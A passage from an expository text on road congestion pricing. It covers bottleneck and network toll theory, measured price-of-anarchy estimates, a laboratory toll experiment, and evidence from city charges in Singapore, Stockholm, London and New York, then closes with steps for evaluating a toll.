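| 9:24 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The queue forms because cars reach the bridge at 6,000 an hour, twice its capacity, between 7:24 and 8:12. A toll equal to the waiting time in the third column, converted into money, makes every arrival time equally attractive without a queue. Drivers then reach the bridge at a steady 3,000 an hour and get to work at the same times as before. The total cost, excluding tolls, falls from 4,800 hours to 2,400. Each driver's toll and schedule costs still add up to the equivalent of 48 minutes, so the whole saving becomes toll revenue.

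A constant toll would achieve nothing here, because it adds the same charge to every arrival time. But the designer doesn't need to know how much people dislike being early or late. If all drivers value time equally, the designer can work out the toll for each arrival time from the queue at that time.

If an operator can decide when each vehicle passes, as on a lane reserved for automated vehicles, the toll instead serves to discourage drivers from misreporting when they want to travel. In *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model*, Sakai and Kawase (2026) consider a system where drivers report a preferred time slot and the operator schedules them to minimise the total cost of being early or late. Each driver pays the shadow price of capacity at the assigned time. Under conditions on how preferred times are distributed and how costs rise, halving the width of the slots cuts both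 the most a driver can gain by misreporting and the efficiency lost to coarse slots to about a quarter of their previous values. Without the toll, drivers can gain by misreporting however narrow the slots are.

Tolls are harder to set in a network of bottlenecks, because a toll on one road changes when traffic reaches the next. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, August 2026) determines which patterns of traffic over time an authority can sustain with tolls that vary by road and time but are the same for all drivers, even if drivers value time differently. If all drivers share one destination, and driving takes some time even on empty roads, tolls can sustain any pattern in which no traffic leaves the destination again. This holds when drivers care about travel time and tolls and the traffic ends after a finite period. These patterns can include wasteful ones,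 so the authority still has to work out which pattern it wants.

With several destinations, Graf and colleagues freeze travel times at their values under the desired traffic pattern. They then assign drivers to routes to minimize total travel time, without exceeding the desired traffic on any road at any moment. Under a technical condition, suitable bounded tolls exist exactly when one of these minimizing assignments reproduces the desired pattern. The method resembles the one for drivers with different price sensitivities, with a separate shadow price for each road at each moment.

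These theorems guarantee that some equilibrium produces the desired traffic but, unlike Sandholm's result for two departure times, they don't show that drivers will reach it. Graf and colleagues cite work by Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch on networks of Vickrey's queues with constant tolls, where different equilibria can have different costs and traffic may not reach a steady state in finite time.

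## Testing the toll on people and judging the result

A correctly calculated toll can still achieve little, either because drivers already use the roads fairly well or because they respond in ways the model leaves out. A designer can look into the first possibility before charging anyone by estimating the price of anarchy on real roads.

### How much selfish routing costs in real cities

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) mapped the main roads of Boston, London and New York and calculated the ratio for one trip in each city. At the traffic level where the ratio was highest, drivers from Harvard Square to Boston Common took 30 per cent longer in equilibrium than under the best plan. The excess was up to 28 per cent in New York and 24 per cent in London. They assumed that delay rises with the tenth power of traffic, for which the highest possible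 ratio is about 3.5. Boston's 1.30 is well below that limit but is probably still too high for the city as a whole, because it applies only to the worst traffic level and the model leaves out all other trips.

In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016), Çolak, Lima and González used mobile phone records to estimate where people drive during the morning rush in five cities, then calculated the average trip time in minutes.

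| City | Empty roads | Best plan | Equilibrium | Equilibrium ÷ best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 31.0 | 33.6 | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 1.06 |

The best plan would save the average driver between 1 and 3 minutes. Selfish routing accounts for only 16 to 28 per cent of the time lost to congestion. The rest comes from the number of people driving at the same hour, which no choice of routes can change.

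Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, found a much higher ratio for highways in Eastern Massachusetts. It averaged about 1.5 in the evening rush hours of April 2012 and exceeded 2.2 on some days on one part of the network. They inferred traffic from recorded speeds, then trips and delay curves from traffic, so errors could build up at each step. Their model also omits local streets. The three estimates for Boston, 1.05, 1.3 and 1.5, are based on different assumptions about roads, trips and delay curves. The lowest covers the most complete set of trips and is the best guide to what rerouting could save across the city, although it too comes from a model.

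Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) measured trips directly in *Routing Games in the Wild*. In Singapore, 15,875 students carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds on the way to school. Monnot and colleagues divided the recorded travel times by the times the same trips would take without congestion. The resulting ratio of 1.34 is an upper limit on the price of anarchy, because no routing plan can beat congestion-free travel times. The limit was 1.18 for students on public transport and 1.86 for those who went by car. The limit for cars is very loose. The same calculation for Rio in the table gives 1.68, although the price of anarchy there is only 1.08. Singapore already had road tolls, so these figures do not describe untolled traffic.

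The students' trips suggest that habit also wastes time. About 94 per cent of those who used the same means of transport every day kept to the same route. Yet students who were not the fastest in their group took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than a neighbour who left at about the same time for the same school. Some of them may have preferred a cheaper route or one they could share with friends. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of Rio during the 2016 Olympics in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7 per cent longer than under either selfish or altruistic routing. Habit may therefore waste as much time as selfishness, and better information may address it more directly than a toll.

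### Why the ratio stays below the worst case

On Pigou's roads, the ratio reaches its worst case of 4/3 only at a demand of 1. It is 1 at any demand up to 1/2 and 1.14 at a demand of 2. At a demand of 10 it is 1.03, because nearly all drivers have to use road 2 under any plan.

*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic on every network with polynomial costs. In light traffic, drivers hardly delay each other, so each driver's fastest route is also best for everyone. In heavy traffic, the constant part of the delay becomes negligible. If the remaining part rises with the same power of traffic on every road, the potential is a fixed fraction of the social cost, so the same flow minimizes both. In the Sioux Falls network, the ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour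 and about 1.005 at the median traffic level of 360,000.

Traffic in a city can be at a standstill even when the ratio is near 1 and no change of routes would help. In that case the designer should look at whether and when people travel by car.

### Tolls in the laboratory

*A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll* (Hartman, 2009) tested whether people respond to a correctly calculated toll. In each of ten sessions, 18 players (17 in one session) chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 + Q minutes when Q players used it. They started with 8,500 points and lost 10 for each minute of travel, and 50 points were worth a dollar. After 20 rounds without a toll, they played 20 with a 60-point toll on the bridge, equivalent to 6 minutes of travel.

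With 18 players, the total travel time is

Q(9 + Q) + 20(18 − Q) = Q² − 11Q + 360.

The players' total travel time is lowest, at 330 minutes, when 5 or 6 of them take the bridge. Hartman predicted that 11 would take it without the toll, which makes both routes take 20 minutes, and that 5 would take it with the toll.

| | No toll | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted players on the bridge | 11 | 5 |
| Average observed | 10.88 | 5.65 |
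| Standard deviation | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Average travel time in minutes | 20.20 | 18.51 |
| Excess over the lowest possible time | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with the lowest possible time | 2% | 48.5% |

The toll achieved about 90 per cent of the possible saving. The average load was almost ideal, but players kept over- and undershooting it from round to round, which caused nearly all the remaining loss. Because total time depends on Q², its average exceeds the total time at the average load by the variance of the load. With the toll, that variance was about 3.6, close to the roughly 3.3 minutes by which the average total time exceeded the minimum.

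The players gained nothing from the toll before any refund. Each lost about 204 points per round with it, compared with 202 without it, because the payments slightly outweighed the time saved.

Every group played without the toll first, so experience may explain part of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 11 bridge users to 6. The habit of using the bridge also seems to have slowed players' response to the toll. One group had 13, 8, 7 and 7 players on the bridge in its first four tolled rounds.

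Hartman knew the exact delay on the bridge, gave everyone the same value of time and calculated a fixed toll from the optimum. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to the right toll, but it does not show that an authority can find that toll. In another part of the experiment, players waited in the laboratory afterwards instead of losing points for travel time, and they could shorten the wait by paying to use the bridge. Outcomes then varied substantially between groups, probably because some people minded waiting more than others.

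The game also had no seriously bad equilibrium. To test whether people get stuck in one, an experimenter could start pairs of players on the long options of the earlier two-player game. If the pairs stayed there with the toll but left without it, the theoretical worst case would be a practical concern.

In *Road Pricing and Access Burden Avoidance*, Pickhardt and Meinhold tested another way a toll can do harm. They compared no toll with a toll that creates a loss like the one in Braess's network and a toll that does not. The harmful toll caused a loss among real players too, so a designer cannot count on people to avoid the paradox. In *Congestion pricing and welfare*, Anderson, Holt and Reiley (2008) ran an entry experiment, in which players chose whether to use the crowded resource at all. Hartman's players all had to travel, so the toll in that experiment could not deter worthwhile trips.

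### Peak-hour charges in Bangalore

Kreindler (2018), in *The Welfare Effect of Road Congestion Pricing*, studied commuters in Bangalore. A smartphone app recorded more than 100,000 trips, and a randomised trial tested two charges, one for setting out at peak times and one for driving through a small area.

The commuters' responses showed that they valued time highly and were moderately inflexible about when they travelled. Kreindler (2024) combined these preferences with estimates of how traffic slows Bangalore's roads, and simulated the best charges for everyone. These charges would reduce travel time slightly and bring commuters only a small gain, mainly because delay in Bangalore rises moderately and linearly with traffic density.

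The time a toll saves depends on how steeply travel time rises with traffic, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel at the peak and 700 just before it, and a trip takes 30 + 20x minutes when x thousand drivers are on the road. If a charge moves 50 drivers to the earlier period, total travel time drops from 80,800 minutes to 80,300. If each of those 50 dislikes the earlier start as much as 10 minutes of driving, their inconvenience cancels the saving. If a trip instead took 30 + 20x⁴ minutes, the same move would save about 3,140 minutes of travel time.

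In Vickrey's bottleneck model, by contrast, a toll can remove the queue without changing when anyone arrives at work. The Bangalore estimates suggest that a designer should measure the delay curve before relying on that model. Kreindler concludes that spreading out peak-hour traffic offers commuters limited benefits in cities like Bangalore. A charge that replaces car trips with bus trips could still help them more.

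### Charges in Singapore, Stockholm and London

City charges are much simpler than a marginal-cost toll on every road.

| City | What a car driver pays for | How the price varies |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Passing a charging point | By place and time, in short steps |
| Stockholm | Crossing the boundary in either direction | By time of day, with a daily maximum |
| London | Driving in the zone on a given day | One price during charging hours |
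| New York | Entering the zone, at most once a day | A peak and an overnight price |

Singapore comes closest. Since 1998 its authority has charged electronically at many points and regularly reviewed the prices, raising them where traffic is too slow and lowering them where it moves faster than necessary. This resembles adjusting a toll in rounds, except that the authority targets a range of speeds instead of the externality. The earlier scheme, which began in 1975, required drivers to buy a daily licence to enter the centre in the morning. The government had aimed to reduce traffic by 25 to 30 per cent, but the number of vehicles entering in the restricted hours fell by about 44 per cent, which suggests that the price may have been too high.

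Stockholm offers unusually clear evidence of a toll's effect on traffic because the city turned its charge on, off and on again. During a trial in the first seven months of 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent, according to an evaluation by Jonas Eliasson and colleagues. Queuing times on many approach roads fell by a third or more. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended and disappeared again when the charge returned in 2007. The revenue has paid for roads and, later, extending the metro.

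London introduced a daily charge of £5 in 2003 and raised it to £18 in January 2026. Transport for London reported that about 18 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and that delays fell by about 30 per cent. By 2008, delays had returned to their level before the charge, although traffic was still lower. The agency blamed roadworks and the transfer of road space to buses and pedestrians. Delays might have been even worse without the charge, which a simple comparison with 2002 would miss. Most of the revenue has gone to public transport, especially buses.

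### New York since January 2025

New York charges most cars up to $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street, excluding two highways along the edges. The overnight price is a quarter of the peak price. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* reports that the charge will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. According to slides from a June 2026 Transportation Research Board webinar, the law requires the tolls to support $15 billion of transport projects. The price therefore has to meet a revenue target, regardless of the size of the externality.

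The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which receives the toll money, published its first full evaluation, the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report*, in January 2026. These are its main traffic results, all for 2025.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone or the two highways, January to October | −11% |
| Distance driven in the zone, January to September | −7.1% |
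| Speed in the zone and on the two highways, January to October | +4.6% |
| Morning speed on crossings into the zone, January to October | +23% |
| Trucks entering on October weekdays | −2% |

The speed figures compare 2025 with the year before, so they also reflect everything else that changed. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh, Vasserman and colleagues (2025) used a weighted mix of comparison areas to estimate what speeds would have been without the charge, and found that it raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. The two results cover different periods and roads, but their method is better suited to isolating the effect of the charge. A traffic modeller writing in Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* had expected speeds in the zone to rise by 4 to 5 per cent and net revenue to reach at least $60 million a month, but revenue has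 struggled to reach $50 million.

So far, most of the evidence suggests that the toll has not pushed traffic into other neighbourhoods. Critics had feared it would, and Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* reports that New Jersey went to court partly over this. Cook and colleagues found that trips also became faster across the wider metropolitan area, perhaps because people who stopped driving into Manhattan also stopped using the roads that lead there. The official environmental assessment had predicted more trucks on the Cross-Bronx Expressway, but that increase did not happen, according to Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026).

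The evidence for individual neighbourhoods is weaker. Streetsblog NYC's *Komanoff Data Show South Bronx Isn't Seeing Increased Traffic From Congestion Pricing* (2025) found no statistically significant change in speeds there and concluded that traffic had not increased. But a statistical test can miss a small change, and a road with spare capacity can carry more traffic at the same speed.

The two-step price also has side effects. The weekday peak price applies from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. The MTA found that more vehicles than before enter between 4 and 5 a.m., and that entries fall most between 5 and 7 a.m. Entries also fall by nearly 20 per cent between 7 and 9 p.m. The charge is the same at 5 a.m. as at 8 a.m., although an extra car probably causes much less delay at 5. A price that followed the load would rise gradually and have more of its effect in the busiest hours.

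The charge also does not depend on distance, so a driver who parks just inside the boundary pays as much as one who drives around all day. Taxis and app-based cars pay a small charge per trip, which they add to the fare. Their share of all vehicles entering the zone or using the two highways on weekdays rose from about 27.5 to 33.8 per cent, although the earlier count may have missed some of them.

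By October 2025, the charge had raised $468 million for public transport, after expenses. Whether a driver gains depends on the time saved. Someone who values time at $30 an hour would have to save 18 minutes a day to make up for a $9 toll. The higher speeds are unlikely to save most drivers that much, so many who pay are probably worse off unless they also benefit from better trains and buses.

Headlines about the charge can make its effects look larger than they do in the full evaluation. The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) reported that crossing speeds were up by as much as 51 per cent and that pollution in the zone was down 22 per cent, a figure from researchers at Cornell University. The average improvement on morning crossings was 23 per cent, and the evaluation found no significant change in fine particles or nitrogen oxides around the region. According to the NYC Health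 Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling*, vehicles produce only about 14 per cent of the city's fine-particle emissions. Even if traffic accounts for more of the pollution in Manhattan, it would be surprising if a 7 per cent cut in driving reduced pollution by 22 per cent.

### What a fall in traffic shows

A fall in traffic shows that people respond to the price. To find out whether they are better off, the designer must also count the value of the trips they no longer make.

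As a rough illustration from the New York figures, if vehicles cover 7.1 per cent fewer miles at a speed 4.6 per cent higher, the total time they spend driving falls by about 11 per cent. But each remaining mile takes only 4.4 per cent less time. The rest of the reduction comes from miles no longer driven, and some of the trips that stopped were worth something to the people who made them.

A toll can reduce traffic so much that its benefit disappears. In the earlier example of a single road that people can choose not to use, the best toll reduces traffic by a third and raises the net value, which is the value of the trips minus the delay, from 1/8 to 1/6. A toll twice as high reduces traffic by two thirds and returns the net value to 1/8, although each trip takes only a third as long as it did without a toll.

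The best plan may also involve more traffic. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (Beck, Giancola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 units of traffic, a direct road and a two-road detour. The delay on each road is 1 + 0.15(x/20)⁴ at a load of x. In equilibrium, 16.8 units take the detour, while the optimum sends 21.6 that way. Each unit on the detour uses two roads, so the sum of the loads rises by about 7 per cent, yet total travel time falls by about 9 per cent. If the three roads are equally long, an authority that judged its toll by the distance driven would wrongly conclude that the toll had failed.

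### Checking a toll step by step

The designer should start collecting data well before the toll begins, on both tolled and untolled roads. The counts need to cover different seasons, days and times. New York's baseline for vehicle entries relied on counts from one Wednesday in October 2022 and one in October 2023, which the MTA adjusted for the month and for weekends. If traffic would have been 2 per cent below that baseline without the charge, the charge reduced traffic by about 9 per cent, not the 11 per cent measured against the baseline.

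The next task is to estimate what would have happened without the toll. Similar places without a toll can serve as a comparison, as long as traffic there followed the same trend beforehand and the toll does not divert traffic to them. Suspending the toll temporarily, as Stockholm did, is a stronger test. In a small system, such as a company's car parks or shared machines, the designer can switch the toll on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Each period must be long enough for people to adjust, since Hartman's players needed several rounds to do so.

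The designer should then measure total delay on every road that drivers might switch to, because measuring only the tolled roads can be misleading. In the earlier example with three parallel roads, a marginal-cost toll on road 3 alone reduced its traffic by 39 per cent but raised total delay by 4 per cent. Highways with one tolled lane raise the same problem. Cody Cook and Pearl Li, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Low Income Drivers Gain from Congestion Pricing* (2023), point out that drivers who leave the tolled lane slow down drivers in the other lanes. If the number or timing of trips changes, the designer should also estimate what the lost trips were worth and how much people dislike travelling at other times.

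Toll payments should be reported separately from delay. The designer can report the change in delay, then the change in delay plus tolls, and finally the result after subtracting collection costs and adding what people get back. The designer should break down each figure by group, because the total depends on how one person's loss is compared with another's gain. In a case study of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) shows that the toll rate at which traffic looks least efficient depends on the assumptions behind that comparison.

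If total delay is still well above the optimum, the designer should first check whether some drivers could save time and money by switching routes if no one else switched. If so, traffic has not reached equilibrium, and better travel information may be enough. If no driver could, the designer should compare the toll on each road with the current externality, because a wrong delay curve or a change in demand may have made the toll too high or too low.

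If the tolls are correct and no one gains by switching alone, a bad equilibrium may explain a poor result. Another sign of a bad equilibrium is that similar groups settle into different patterns under the same tolls. Hartman's experiment showed no sign of this, since the average number of bridge users did not differ significantly between sessions. Revenue is not a reliable guide, as the two-player game showed.

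The most direct test is for a navigation service or dispatcher to recommend the optimal routes to everyone for a few weeks and then stop. If total delay falls and stays low afterwards with the same tolls and demand, the earlier pattern was probably a bad equilibrium. If drivers drift back to their old routes, the tolls do not sustain the optimal routes, and the designer should recheck the delay curves and how drivers value time.
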